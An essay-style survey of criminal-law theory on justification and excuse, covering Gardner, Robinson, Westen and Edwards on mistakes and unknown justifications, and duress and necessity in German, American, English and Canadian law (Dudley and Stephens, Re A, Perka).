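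Gardner argues that "I was as brave as I was capable of being" is an empty defence, because it means no more than "I was as brave as I was", which every coward can truthfully say. A pianist can be able to play a sonata that she is not playing, but Gardner thinks courage exists only when someone exercises it. On his account, a brave person sees danger as a challenge, rather than feeling the same dread as everyone else and overcoming it. Someone who shrinks back does not see the danger that way, so at that moment he has no unused courage, though he may learn to be braver or unexpectedly act bravely next week.

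Perhaps level-headedness is different, and means controlling panic by will-power. The soldier could then plead that he had only so much will-power, but Gardner asks why this should help him. We would not accept "I've always been a bit of a panicker" as an excuse, and a lifelong shortage of will-power seems no better. If he lacked the capacity that a soldier at a checkpoint should have, he was unfit for the job.

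Victor Tadros, another British theorist of criminal law, tried to find a case of unused virtue. A man in a pub lets a friend buy the first round of drinks and buys the second himself. Tadros says that during the first round the man had a capacity for generosity that he didn't use. Gardner replies that buying both rounds would have been excessive, so the man missed no opportunity for generosity. Gardner seems right about the pub, but a firefighter who has gone calmly into nine burning buildings and freezes outside the tenth does seem to have had courage that she failed to use. Barry Mitchell raises a similar objection, that someone may think of his own safety on one occasion and of other people's on the next. Gardner replies that Mitchell is discussing what causes courage, while Gardner himself is discussing what counts as courage. But even on that question, it is natural to say that the firefighter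 was capable of better.

In another reply to Hart, Gardner agrees that the law should define offences so that everyone can avoid committing them, because people need to be able to guide themselves by those definitions. But like Fletcher, he thinks that excuses aren't meant to guide anyone. A man who gives in to a threat partly because he expects a court to excuse him thereby loses the excuse. So a timid person receives the same guidance as a brave one.

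That answers Hart's point about planning one's life around the law, but not the simpler complaint that we shouldn't blame people for missing a standard they could never have met. Suppose an army conscripts a man whom no training could have made steady, and puts him at the checkpoint. Gardner would say that his panic reflects badly on him because it shows he is unfit for his role, which is what Gardner means by reflecting badly. The panic may well show that he was a bad soldier. But the army gave him a role he did not choose and could not fill, so it is less clear that he deserves blame, and still less clear that he deserves punishment.

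### A justified fear and an unjustified act

Gardner also describes excuses in terms of beliefs and emotions. In *The Mysterious Case of the Reasonable Person*, Gardner (2001) says that "reasonable" in law generally means "justified", even where the defence is an excuse. Someone who kills under provocation may have been justified in losing his temper, though not in killing. For Gardner, this is the same idea as living up to a standard of character, because saying that a person's anger was justified means that he was not too hot-tempered.

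Westen, among others, objects that if the soldier responded reasonably to his situation, he seems to have been justified, and the category of excuse disappears. Gardner (2009), in *The Logic of Excuses and the Rationality of Emotions*, replies that an excused person was justified in something other than what he did. The soldier was justified in his fear but not in what he did out of fear.

The reply works only if an emotion can be reasonable when the act it leads to is not. Gardner defends this with an example from the philosopher Robert Adams. Jack, an art lover visiting Chartres cathedral for the first time, had planned to stay for the morning, but he is so excited that he stays all day, looking even at carvings he doesn't much enjoy. He misses dinner and has to drive for hours in the dark, which he hates. He would have done better to skip the carvings, but a man who could coolly skip them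 would probably have enjoyed the rest of the cathedral much less. Jack's enthusiasm was worth having as a whole, although some of what it led him to do was a mistake.

The same might be true of the soldier's fear. A sentry who feels no alarm after a specific warning will sooner or later let a bomber through, so a good sentry should be on edge. He can't stop being on edge for the one motorist who is reaching for her documents. His fear could therefore be justified by its effects over many days at the checkpoint, even though the shot he fired out of fear that day was not justified at all.

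Gardner holds that an excuse depends on the reasons for the emotion, not the reasons for the act, so an act can be fully excused even if there was no reason to do it. The motorist was unarmed, for example, so there may have been no reason to shoot her. An excuse therefore differs from a partial justification, which requires some real reasons for the act, though not enough to justify it fully.

The theory would also explain why fear and anger excuse more readily than greed or envy. People often have good reason to be afraid, but it is hard to think of a good reason to be greedy. A theory based only on pressure would not easily account for the difference, because greed can be just as hard to resist as fear.

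### Excuse and exemption

Gardner thinks theorists often miss the difference between an excuse and an exemption such as infancy because "responsible" has two meanings. It can mean that a person must bear the consequences of what she did, such as punishment, or that she is able to answer for it. Someone who offers an excuse denies that she should bear the consequences, but offering it shows that she can answer for herself. Strawson drew a similar line between a person who steps on someone's hand by accident and a person whom it makes no sense to resent. A review of *Fundamentals of Criminal Law* notes that Simester, too, treats moral responsibility as a threshold that someone with insane delusions may fail to reach.

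Gardner argues that the accused has reason to care which plea succeeds, even if either would lead to acquittal. His example is from the English law of the time. Under the Homicide Act 1957, both provocation and diminished responsibility reduced murder to manslaughter. (Parliament has since replaced provocation with a defence of loss of control.) The courts defined provocation narrowly, so a woman who had killed a violent husband often found it easier to plead that "battered woman syndrome" had diminished her responsibility. That plea required her to present what she did as a symptom, whereas provocation let her give her reasons, such as that she saw no other escape or thought he would attack the children next. Gardner believes that any self-respecting person would rather have others judge her reasons than have them conclude that she had none worth judging.

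Ronnie Mackay and Barry Mitchell complained that this adds to the stigma of mental illness. Gardner replied that mental illness is a misfortune that everyone, including those who have it, should want cured, and that saying so is no excuse for treating ill people badly. He also accepts that a defendant facing a severe enough sentence may sensibly use whatever defence will work. In such cases he blames the law for setting penalties so high that people have to demean themselves to avoid them.

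Horder ranks defences on a ladder of six rungs, with justifications near the top, excuses in the middle and denials of responsibility at the bottom. Husak, in *A Liberal Theory of Excuses*, doubts this order. In his example, Smith lawfully injures an impoverished thief who is running off with Smith's television, while Jones, a young child, injures another child in a schoolyard fight. Husak would be less ashamed to have been Jones, even though Smith's defence is several rungs higher.

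Gardner, discussing a nearly identical case, answers that shame is the wrong measure. A complete defence of either kind leaves no one to blame. He says justification is better only in that a justified person has come closer to doing what reason required. He also suspects that we are more willing to forgive children, but that is a separate matter. His answer protects the ranking of justification above excuse but makes it less important. A defendant might reasonably want to know which defence reflects better on her, and Husak's example suggests that she can't always tell from the ranking.

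### Partial excuses and mitigation

Many excuses are incomplete. Someone may have had good reason to be angry, but not as angry as he was, or he may have been sane but less able than most people to control himself. The law can treat this as a partial excuse, which usually means convicting him of a lesser offence, as when provocation reduces murder to manslaughter. It can also treat it as mitigation, which means convicting him of the full offence but giving him a lighter sentence.

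The choice matters even when the time in prison is the same. In *Interview of Prof. Andrew Simester* (Dsouza 2024), Simester says that he regards punishment as secondary to conviction. A murder conviction labels someone a murderer, and if he was only partly to blame, a shorter sentence does not correct that label. However, courts can mitigate a sentence for reasons that have no bearing on guilt. Acting out of character does not excuse an offence, but Gardner allows that it may be a reason for mercy if the offender is also remorseful. Sendor likewise thinks that character should affect the punishment and not the verdict.

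Horder wants partial excuses to be available much more widely. According to Husak, Horder defines an excuse as an explanation that puts the wrongdoer's conduct in such a favourable moral light that it seems wrong to convict him, at least of the full offence. A court should still refuse the excuse if accepting it would damage some common good, for example by encouraging false claims or weakening respect for the law. Horder proposes second-degree versions of nearly all crimes for people whose disabilities make it much harder to obey the law. Morse (1998), in *Excusing and The New Excuse Defenses*, had already argued for a general partial excuse. Gardner's theory is hard to reconcile with either proposal, because it does not lower the standard for people who find it harder to meet.

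Horder's proposal fits the conscript better than Gardner's theory does, but it is hard to apply. Husak points out that courts would have to distinguish people who lack normal self-control from people who have it but don't use it. He also asks what the "favourable light" is relative to. If being seventeen puts a burglar in a better light, we must be comparing him with an older burglar, but the theory leaves open how much older.

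Horder would also give a partial excuse to some people who break the law because their conscience demands it, mainly where they violate nobody's rights. A driver whose religion forbids him to give a blood sample has a better claim than a parent whose religion forbids calling a doctor for a seriously ill child. But Horder would also excuse the survivor of a suicide pact who killed his wife at her request and then failed to kill himself, though only partially, because the man seriously violated his wife's rights. Husak is less sure that the excuse should be only partial.

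## Reasonable mistakes and unknown justifications

Gardner assumes that the soldier at the checkpoint did wrong when he shot a motorist who was only reaching for her documents. Some theorists would dispute this because the soldier had strong grounds for thinking she was armed. If such grounds are enough to justify the shooting, he needs no excuse. The reverse case is just as difficult. Suppose the motorist really had been a bomber, and the soldier had shot her because he disliked her face. There would have been an excellent reason to shoot her, but he would not have known about it.

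Robinson (1996), in *Competing Theories of Justification*, contrasts two approaches to reasonable mistakes and unknown justifications. On the deeds theory, which he defends, the facts justify an act, whatever the agent knew or intended. On a reasons theory, justification depends wholly or partly on what she believed or why she acted. The *Model Penal Code* uses a simple reasons theory based only on belief, so a person may use force if she believes she needs it to defend herself. Fletcher and Gardner also require the attack to be real, and the defender must know of it (Fletcher) or act because of it (Gardner).

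An example from the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff, which Westen (2018), in *Unwitting Justification*, discusses at length, helps to separate these views. Jill has always wanted to murder Earl because she dislikes his nose. She sees him in a restaurant and shoots him dead. Unknown to her, Earl was about to murder a business rival at the restaurant, and shooting him was the only way to prevent it. Changing what Earl is doing and why Jill shoots gives four cases. (Jill defends someone else rather than herself, but this makes no difference here.)

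| What happens | Is the threat real? | Does Jill shoot to stop a threat? | Facts alone (Robinson) | Belief alone (*Model Penal Code*) | Facts and awareness or reasons (Fletcher, Gardner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earl aims at his rival, and Jill shoots to save the rival | Yes | Yes | Justified | Justified | Justified |
| Earl is about to kill his rival, but Jill shoots because of his nose | Yes | No | Killing justified, but Jill guilty of attempted murder | Murder | Murder |
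| Earl aims a convincing toy gun, and Jill shoots to save the rival | No | Yes, by reasonable mistake | Excused | Justified | Excused |
| Earl is eating his lunch, and Jill shoots because of his nose | No | No | Murder | Murder | Murder |

### The agent who does not know

Real cases like Jill's are extremely rare, and Westen doubts that theorists could document any except perhaps *R v Dadson*, an English case from 1850. Dadson, a constable, shot and wounded a man called Waters who was running away with stolen wood. The law allowed a constable to shoot a fleeing felon if there was no other way to arrest him. Stealing wood was a felony only if the thief had earlier convictions for it. Waters had them, but Dadson didn't know that when he fired, so the court held that he was not justified.

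Gardner reads this ruling as requiring both that Waters was a felon and that Dadson knew or believed he was. A constable might know about a man's felony but shoot him because of a private grudge, so believing that someone is a felon is different from shooting him for that reason. But nobody can act on a fact he is unaware of, so Dadson's ignorance was enough to defeat his plea. The difference between the accused's beliefs and his reasons became crucial in a later case, *R v Thain* (1985).

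Gardner supports the ruling with a distinction between guiding and explanatory reasons. A guiding reason applies to a person whether or not she notices it, and an explanatory reason is the one she acts on. The danger to Earl's rival gave Jill a guiding reason to shoot, but she shot because of Earl's nose. Gardner thinks a justification requires a guiding reason that is also the agent's explanatory reason. He therefore rejects the compromise that Jill was justified "objectively" but not "subjectively". As he sees it, a single justification requires both the right facts and the right motive, and Jill lacked the motive.

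Robinson replies that Jill is liable at most for an attempt. In a passage quoted in Chin's *Unjustified*, he defines justified conduct in general as conduct that follows the law's rules and that we should encourage, or at least tolerate, in similar circumstances in future. If Earl were about to kill someone tomorrow, we would want somebody to shoot him, so on this view Jill did not cause a death that the law is meant to prevent. But she thought she was doing so, like a pickpocket who reaches into an empty pocket thinking there is something to steal. By the same reasoning, Dadson would have been guilty only of attempting to wound Waters unlawfully.

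Westen agrees with Robinson and points out that the dispute is narrower than it looks. Under the *Model Penal Code*, someone can be guilty of an attempt even if the facts made the crime impossible, so long as she acted with the necessary intention and did what she thought would bring it about. Jill meets this test whether the law defines justification by facts or by beliefs, so both sides can punish her. They disagree about whether to punish her for murder or attempted murder, which usually matters because many attempts carry lighter penalties.

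To settle this, Westen asks why the law punishes completed crimes more severely than attempts. He takes his answer from Plato's *Laws*. A would-be murderer who misses has done everything he thought necessary to kill, so he deserves as much punishment as one who hits. But a community that has escaped a death feels relief, and it may properly express that relief by punishing him less than he deserves. Westen thinks people would also be relieved that Jill shot Earl, because otherwise an innocent man would have died. In a similar example, Jack maliciously burns Jane's cornfield, unaware that a forest fire is approaching, and the burnt ground saves the town. If firefighters had burned the field to stop the fire, the town would have treated them as heroes.

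This is a good reason for giving Jill and Jack lighter sentences, but a weaker one for saying that what they did was justified. Westen himself says that the good results were not due to their efforts. A court could deny that either was justified and still convict them only of attempts. An act can also be justified without people being relieved at its result. Westen imagines five villagers who fire on a bomber crew in revenge for some dead animals. They don't realise that the crew is about to bomb a military target, and that the bombing would kill them but save a hundred civilians. Even if the villagers could have justifiably fired in self-defence had they known this, people would regret the result, and Westen accepts that this regret may be a reason to convict them of homicide rather than an attempt.

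Steinhoff thinks it incoherent to call Jill's killing of Earl justified and also convict her of an attempt, because she fired only one shot and it cannot have been both justified and unjustified. Westen answers that an attempt is a crime of intention, which is complete once a person has acted on an intention to do something unjustified, and that later good fortune can't undo it. Suppose a shopkeeper shoots at a fleeing shoplifter and misses, and the police who come to investigate notice a fire nearby and save many families. The shopkeeper is still guilty of attempted murder.

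Westen seems right about the shopkeeper, but the example may help Gardner too. If an unforeseen rescue neither excuses nor justifies the shopkeeper's attempt, then perhaps it shouldn't justify Jill's killing either. Westen can reply that the law defines murder partly by the harm done, and attempts by what the person intended.

Steinhoff also argues that, if only facts counted, almost nobody could justify killing in self-defence. Jill could in principle have knocked Earl's bullet out of the air by firing at exactly the right moment and angle, so it was never strictly necessary to kill him. Westen thinks this misunderstands the necessity requirement. He is probably right, since no court would expect such a shot, but a deeds theorist then has to ask what Jill could reliably have done. That depends partly on what she knew and how well she could shoot, so even a deeds theorist cannot ignore the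 agent entirely.

### The reasonable mistake

Edwards (2025), in *Justification as Excuse Plus*, gives an example of a reasonable mistake. Someone rushes at a woman, shouting aggressively and wielding a samurai sword. She reasonably believes that she must kill the person to save herself, and does so, but the person posed no threat to anyone. She would be acquitted under all the theories in the table, but they differ on whether she did anything wrong.

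As Westen notes, under the *Model Penal Code* even an unreasonable belief that one must kill to save oneself defeats a charge of attempted murder. In *People v. Goetz* (1986), New York's highest court rejected that approach and required the belief to be reasonable. Only reasonable mistakes raise the question discussed here without the complication of carelessness.

According to *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense*, those who call her defence an excuse usually argue that intentionally harming someone wrongs that person unless he or she has become liable to the harm. The argument is especially persuasive in the checkpoint case, because the motorist was only getting out her documents, as drivers at checkpoints are supposed to do. It would be strange to tell her family that nobody had wronged her.

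Robinson also thinks a deeds theory makes the law's rules of conduct clearer. People can understand a rule that allows them to shoot someone who is about to kill. But if a court says the soldier's shot was justified, they may conclude that soldiers are allowed to shoot harmless motorists. Robinson's rule also fits the way people decide what to do. The soldier asks himself whether the motorist is reaching for a gun, not whether he believes she is. A gun would have given him a reason to shoot, but she had no gun.

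Greenawalt, Dressler and the philosopher Marcia Baron would nevertheless call reasonable mistakes justified. Greenawalt's forest ranger burned a firebreak to save a town that was not in danger. If he acted wrongly, he presumably should have done something else. Yet a ranger who left the forest alone on the same evidence would have been reckless with the townspeople's lives. Excusing the ranger would also imply that he did something that needed forgiving, and it is hard to say what that was.

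Thorburn's theory seems to support the same conclusion, because a court that reviews only whether the ranger decided properly does not have to ask where the fire would actually have gone.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "wrong", which can mean either that the victim has a legitimate complaint or that the agent should have chosen differently. The motorist has a complaint even if no sensible adviser who knew only what the soldier knew would have told him not to shoot. Calling the soldier excused recognises her complaint, and calling him justified recognises that his choice was sensible, but neither label conveys both very well.

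The engineer at the sluice judged the risks correctly and was justified, although the camper drowned. This case makes it harder to treat every mistaken defender as merely excused. If the soldier had believed only that there was a 90% chance of a gun, and this was the right estimate on his evidence, he could say that he made no mistake either. One difference is that nobody could have known whether the dam would hold, whereas the motorist knew exactly what she was reaching for. People who think this difference matters can treat the engineer as justified and the soldier as only excused. But anyone who thinks that people should act on the chances as they appear at the time will find it difficult to separate the two cases.

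Christopher (1994), in *Mistake of Fact in the Objective Theory of Justification*, argues that theories like Fletcher's and Robinson's contradict themselves, because in some conflicts each person's conduct is both justified and not justified. Suppose a man and a woman who are strangers meet on a dark road, reasonably take each other for robbers, and draw their guns at the same instant. If her attack on him is unjustified, he is justified in shooting back. But their positions are identical, so she must be justified too, and then he has no unjustified attack to resist. On a theory that bases justification only on belief, both are justified and the contradiction disappears.

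Westen considers a similar case, in which two old enemies meet by chance and try to murder each other at the same moment. He concludes that both were permitted to shoot, because the state would contradict itself if it said that either had caused a wrongful harm. But this means giving up Fletcher's principle that two people can't both be justified in fighting each other. For the strangers on the road, a theorist who relies on facts might do better to say that neither was justified, since neither had a right to draw first, though both would still have an excuse.

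### What ordinary people think

Each side has claimed that its theory better matches what the public thinks. Robinson and Darley (1998), in *Testing Competing Theories of Justification*, tested these claims with social science experiments. They concluded that lay intuitions are consistent with the deeds theory but not with the reasons theory.

This result is stronger evidence against some reasons theories than others. The book chapter *Testing Competing Theories*, which makes the same comparison, describes the alternative to the deeds theory as one based on the actor's belief, "mistaken or not", that she was justified. That is close to the *Model Penal Code*'s position. Fletcher and Gardner, however, agree with Robinson that a mistaken defender is not justified, so if the public agrees, that supports their views as much as his.

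Unknown justifications are a better test between Robinson and Gardner, because Robinson would convict Jill of something less than murder. Even here, people's preferences about punishment would be difficult to interpret. Someone who wants a lighter sentence for Jill may think the killing was justified, or may just be relieved that Earl's rival is alive, as Westen suggests, and think Jill had no justification. Questions about punishment are even less useful for reasonable mistakes, since every theory in the table would let the mistaken defender go free. To learn whether people think the defender was justified or only excused, one would have to ask whether others should do the same in her situation, or whether she wronged the person she shot.

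### A justification as an excuse plus a reason

Edwards combines the facts with the agent's reasoning differently. On his account, a person has a justification only if there was an undefeated reason for what she did and she would still have had an excuse if that reason had been missing. For Edwards, as for Gardner, a person has an excuse if she lived up to what others can reasonably expect of her.

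Edwards's main example is a doctor who performs laser eye surgery on a patient she believes has not consented, because she thinks improving the patient's sight is reason enough. In fact, the patient has consented. This removes the objection to the surgery, so the doctor has an undefeated reason to operate. Under a deeds theory, she would therefore be justified. But if the patient had refused, she would have had no excuse, because doctors should not operate in this way without consent. Edwards concludes that she has no justification.

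The doctor causes trouble for Gardner's early theory too, since better eyesight was both a good reason to operate and her own reason for operating. To explain what has gone wrong, Edwards adapts an example from Simester. An attacker runs towards a woman, intending to push her aside and stab a man standing behind her. The woman doesn't know that the man is in danger, and kills the attacker only to avoid a minor injury. Edwards gives each reason a weight:

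- Not killing the attacker: 99
- Saving the man: 100
- Avoiding a minor injury: 1

Saving the man is enough to outweigh the reason against killing. Gardner thought that when the reasons for an act outweigh the reasons against it, every reason for it is undefeated, so even avoiding the minor injury counts as an undefeated reason. The woman would then be justified, although as far as she knew she was killing someone to avoid a bruise.

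Simester deals with this by requiring the agent's own reason to be at least as weighty as the reasons against the act. Since 1 is less than 99, the woman is not justified. Edwards answers with a case in which someone acts for a selfish reason with a weight of 11. She believes that other people's interests give her two reasons not to act, with weights of 10 and 100, but the weightier one does not exist. Her reason outweighs the only real objection by 11 to 10, so Simester would have to say she was justified. Yet she acted even though, as far as she knew, the objections outweighed her own interests by 110 to 11.

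Edwards's second condition excludes all three people, since none would have had an excuse if the facts had not favoured her. He notes that Gardner came to accept the same condition in a 2010 article. Gardner continued to require that a person act for the undefeated reason, while Edwards leaves open whether this is necessary.

If Edwards is right, the distinction between justification and excuse makes no difference to criminal liability. He assumes that a court should acquit an offender if, and only if, she has one or the other. Under a deeds theory, a court can then acquit her on either ground, because the facts may justify her act even if she reasoned terribly. Under Edwards's theory, she must always show that she reasoned well enough for an excuse. The court should acquit her if she did and convict her if she did not, whether or not there was an undefeated reason for her act. Husak's divided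 jurors could then acquit a woman without agreeing on whether she acted rightly.

Edwards defends the theory by arguing that if courts acquit defendants with a justification or an excuse because they are not at fault, it makes no sense to give a justification to someone who was at fault. Edwards also thinks that fault depends on a person's beliefs and the evidence she should have considered. A fact she had no idea of can't remove her fault, because then she would be blameless by luck. So the doctor was just as much at fault as if the patient had refused, and she should not have a justification.

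Many theorists would reject the first step. They think courts should acquit excused people because they are not at fault, and justified people because they have done nothing wrong. On that view, the doctor might deserve an acquittal despite her bad reasoning. Edwards answers one argument for this view, though he does not claim to refute every version of it. The argument is that if Jill's shot is a crime, a bystander could lawfully use force to prevent it, and Earl would then kill his rival. Edwards replies that only reasonable force is lawful, and that a bystander who knew all the facts would have more reason to let Jill shoot than to stop her.

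Robinson's alternative of convicting for an attempt is harder for Edwards to answer. Much of the appeal of Edwards's argument is that it seems wrong for people who reason as badly as Jill to go free, but convicting her of attempted murder would also prevent that. Her fault shows that she should be guilty of something, but Edwards needs a further argument to show that it should be murder.

Simester offers what may be a counterexample. An English court once allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, although the operation would kill one of them. Simester thinks the operation was justified, but that if it had not been, the surgeons could not possibly have had an excuse. This might mean that they would have had no excuse if the operation had failed to save the stronger twin. Edwards imagines that the stronger twin had an undetectable allergy to an antibiotic used in the surgery, so that both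 twins died. Surely the surgeons would then have had an excuse, since it was reasonable to operate on the information available.

Alternatively, Simester might mean that the surgeons would have had no excuse if they had operated for any reason except to save the stronger twin. This is probably true, but Edwards can accept it, because his theory does not imply that bad motives excuse anyone. On either interpretation, then, the case does not count against his theory. A counterexample would have to involve someone whom the facts justified despite her bad reasoning. Jill and the eye surgeon are the obvious candidates, but using them would assume the point in dispute.

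### Which concept comes first?

Fletcher's three questions put justification before excuse, and Gardner thought that this order reflected the concepts themselves. Since he explained excuses by justified beliefs and emotions, people would have to understand justification first. Edwards argues that this leads to an infinite regress when combined with the condition that Gardner later accepted. Applied to a soldier who shoots at a checkpoint, the regress goes like this:

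1. The shot is justified only if the soldier would have had an excuse had there been no good reason for it.
2. He would have had an excuse for the shot only if he was justified in believing that the motorist was armed.
3. He was justified in that belief only if he would have had an excuse for holding it had there been no good reason to hold it.
4. He would have had an excuse for the belief only if he was justified in whatever led him to it, and so on.

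The third step relies on Gardner's view that justification is the same concept for beliefs as for actions. One could stop the regress by denying this. Edwards prefers to reject the second step, arguing that an act can be excused if the belief behind it was blameless, even if the belief was not justified. Suppose a woman kills a man because she mistakenly believes he is about to murder someone. She does not have good enough reason to believe this, but she is not at fault for believing it. Edwards finds it hard to see why she would be at fault for acting on it.

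If Edwards is right, Gardner had the order backwards, because we must mention excuses to explain justification but can explain excuses without mentioning justification. This depends on some beliefs being blameless but unjustified, and some probably are. At the end of a very long shift, a recruit might misread an ambiguous warning in a way its wording did not support, and we might not blame him. But if we forgive the misreading only because he was exhausted, his defence starts to look like a claim that his capacities were impaired, which Gardner would not count as an excuse.

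Edwards still thinks it is better to be justified than excused. Two soldiers may reason equally well from the same evidence, yet one shoots a real bomber and the other shoots a harmless motorist. A court should acquit both. But only the first succeeded in doing what he had good reason to do, and Edwards, following the philosopher Bernard Williams, thinks such success helps determine how well a person's life goes.

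## Duress and necessity

Duress is a defence based on another person's threat of serious harm, while necessity is based on an emergency, such as a storm or a lack of food. Unlike someone who acts on a mistake, a person under duress usually understands the situation. A woman with a gun to her head knows that the threat is real and knows what she is doing to escape it. The law still has to decide whether she did the right thing or only something forgivable.

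Duress and necessity can each support a justification or an excuse. Agule, in *Distinctive Duress*, holds that duress sometimes permits what would otherwise be forbidden and sometimes works as an ordinary excuse. His examples include a bank teller who gives an armed robber the combination to the vault, and an innocent suspect who makes up a story after hours of interrogation. The teller seems to have done the right thing, since the money matters less than her life. The suspect's story helped nobody, but few people would blame him much for breaking down.

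### Three tests

The German Criminal Code treats necessity as a justification in section 34 and as an excuse in section 35. Under section 34, an act that averts a present danger is not unlawful if the interest it protects "substantially outweighs" the interest it harms. This is stricter than the lesser-evil test in the *Model Penal Code*, which requires only that the harm avoided be greater. Section 35 excuses people who act unlawfully to save themselves, or someone close to them, from certain grave dangers.

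Under Section 2.09 of the *Model Penal Code*, the single test for duress is whether a person of reasonable firmness in the defendant's situation could have resisted the threat.

| | German section 34 | German section 35 | *Model Penal Code* section 2.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the danger | Anything | Anything | Unlawful force by another person |
| What is in danger | Life, limb, liberty, honour, property or another legal interest | Life, limb or liberty | Someone's physical safety |
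| Who is in danger | Anyone | The agent, a relative or someone close | Anyone |
| Main test | The protected interest substantially outweighs the other, and the act is an adequate means | Nobody could expect the agent to accept the danger | A person of reasonable firmness could not have resisted |
| Result | The act is lawful | The act is unlawful, but the agent is not guilty | The agent has a defence, which most commentators call an excuse |

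Section 35 withholds the excuse from people who caused the danger and from those whose legal position requires them to face it, as a soldier's may. Under the section, someone who wrongly believes she is in such danger is also punishable only if she could have avoided the mistake. The defense in Section 2.09 is unavailable to anyone who recklessly got into a situation where threats were likely, for example by joining a violent gang.

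Fletcher explains in *Excuse* why German law excuses people who rescue their relatives but not people who rescue strangers. A threat to a child can overwhelm the child's parent, but the law assumes that someone who intervenes for a stranger chooses freely. That assumption is doubtful when the rescuer can see a knife at the stranger's throat, and the *Model Penal Code* does not make it.

### The driver at gunpoint

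Suppose a gunman threatens to shoot a woman unless she drives her car through a garden wall. Her life substantially outweighs the wall, so section 34 appears to justify her act. Some German scholars would still give her only an excuse, because she is carrying out the gunman's wrong and the owner of the wall should not have to tolerate it. Under the *Model Penal Code* she has the defence of duress, and she can also claim that she chose the lesser evil.

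Now he tells her to hit a cyclist hard enough to break his leg. Her life is worth more than his unbroken leg, but it is less clear that the difference is large enough to let her break an innocent man's leg to save herself. Section 34 also requires an "adequate means", and a court might think that using a bystander's body is never adequate. If section 34 does not justify her act, section 35 will excuse her. A jury applying section 2.09 would very probably acquit her too, without having to decide whether she was right to do it.

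Finally, he tells her to run down two pedestrians, and she kills both. Section 34 cannot justify this, since she has taken two lives to save one. Section 35 may still excuse her, because it does not require the danger she escaped to be greater than the harm she did. Section 2.09 leaves the question of duress to the jury, which might conclude that even a firm person would have given in. Some American states do not allow the jury to consider duress in such a case. The Maine Legislature's *MRS Title 17-A, §103-A. Duress*, for instance, denies the defence to anyone who commits homicide intentionally or knowingly.

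The gunman made the same threat each time, and the driver was presumably just as frightened, but the harm she did to escape changed. This affects a justification directly, because a justification weighs the harm she did against the harm she was threatened with. It affects an excuse less directly. Fletcher says that the wider the gap between the two harms, the more firmness we expect from the person threatened, although an excuse does not formally depend on weighing them.

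If the driver had instead been fleeing a flash flood when she ran down the pedestrians, section 35 would still apply. Section 2.09 would not apply, because a flood is not unlawful force, and the lesser-evil defence would fail. Fletcher finds it hard to distinguish the two cases in principle. *Distinguishing Duress from Necessity* (2018) reports that some courts and commentators treat duress as a type of necessity in which the danger comes from a person. How much firmness anyone could expect of the driver does not depend on whether the state can convict someone else, though one might defend the American rule on the ground that it can at least convict the gunman, while nobody answers for a flood.

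### The lifeboat and the twins

The most famous case on necessity is *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884). Three sailors and a cabin boy, Richard Parker, were adrift in an open boat after their yacht sank. On the twentieth day Dudley, with Stephens's agreement, killed the boy, who was already very weak. The three men fed on his body until a ship rescued them four days later. The jury found that the men would probably have died if they had not eaten him, and that the boy would probably have died before them. The court nevertheless convicted Dudley and Stephens of murder. It held that natural circumstances could neither justify nor excuse homicide. According to Fletcher, the opinion even rejected starvation as an excuse for theft.

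Lord Coleridge, who gave the judgment, asked who was to decide which life to take. It was no more necessary to kill the boy than to kill one of the men, and they chose him because he was the weakest. This is a good argument against calling the killing justified. It doesn't show that the sailors had no excuse, because excusing them would still mean accepting that they should not have killed him.

Coleridge's main answer was that judges must often set "standards we cannot reach ourselves". In its commentary to section 2.09, the American Law Institute takes the opposite position, that the law is "hypocritical" if it imposes a standard that judges will not affirm they should and could meet. In practice the sailors did receive something like an excuse, since the Crown commuted their death sentences to six months in prison. Fletcher thinks a German court would have considered excusing them openly.

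More than a century later, the English Court of Appeal allowed a killing on grounds of necessity. *Re A* (2001) concerned conjoined twins, whom the court called Jodie and Mary. Mary's heart and lungs could not keep her alive, so she depended on blood pumped by Jodie's heart. The doctors expected the strain to kill both girls within months. Separating them would probably save Jodie but would kill Mary almost at once. The parents refused consent, so the hospital asked the court whether it could operate without it.

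Lord Justice Brooke held that necessity could justify the operation if it met three conditions:

1. It was needed to avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil.
2. The surgeons did no more than was reasonably necessary to avoid it.
3. The evil they inflicted was not disproportionate to the evil they avoided.

Lord Justice Brooke distinguished the lifeboat case on the ground that nobody had to choose a victim, because Mary's own condition already meant that she would die early. Lord Justice Ward relied more on the doctors' conflicting duties to their two patients. He also compared Mary to a six-year-old boy shooting at people in a playground, whom others could lawfully kill even though he was not to blame.

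Brooke's distinction is more convincing against Coleridge's argument than against the German Federal Constitutional Court's view of hijacked planes. That court held that a life has the same protection no matter how little of it remains, which would apply to Mary as much as to a doomed passenger. Ward's comparison avoids this problem because it relies on the danger Mary posed to her sister, not on how long Mary had to live.

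An excuse would have been useless to the surgeons, because they were under no pressure that might have overwhelmed them and they wanted to know beforehand what they were allowed to do. If the court could have offered only an excuse, it would in effect have told them not to operate. The sailors, however, were on trial for having already killed and eaten the cabin boy, and a court could have excused them without permitting later crews to do the same.

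### The smugglers' ship

In *R. v. Perka, Nelson, Hines and Johnson* (1984), the Supreme Court of Canada directly addressed whether necessity is a justification or an excuse. A ship carrying marijuana from Colombia to Alaska developed engine trouble in bad weather and headed for the Canadian coast, where it ran aground. The captain feared it would capsize and ordered the crew to unload the cargo. Police seized the marijuana, and prosecutors charged the crew with importing it and possessing it for sale. The crew said they had never meant to bring it into Canada.

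*Necessity as a Justification* points out that both opinions in the case borrow Fletcher's classification. Justice Dickson, writing for the majority, held that necessity was only an excuse. *Self-Defence, Necessity, and Duress* quotes him as saying that the act was wrong but "excused because it was unavoidable". He worried that if necessity could justify an offence, courts would have to decide whether breaking a law had been better policy than obeying it, which he saw as Parliament's job.

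The resulting defence is narrow. The accused must have faced imminent danger and had no reasonable lawful alternative, and the harm done must not have been out of proportion to the harm avoided. The Nova Scotia Courts have since restated these limits, adding that once there is enough evidence to raise the defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The smugglers could use the defence even though they were on a criminal voyage, but the Supreme Court upheld an order for a new trial because the judge had not properly instructed the first jury about lawful alternatives.

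In *Perka v The Queen*, Justice Wilson agreed with the outcome but thought necessity could also be a justification. She limited this to acts that discharge "a duty recognised by law". Someone with two conflicting legal duties may be justified in breaking one to perform the other, provided the choice was rightful and the harm proportionate. Good intentions are not enough, because the law does not always require what is charitable.

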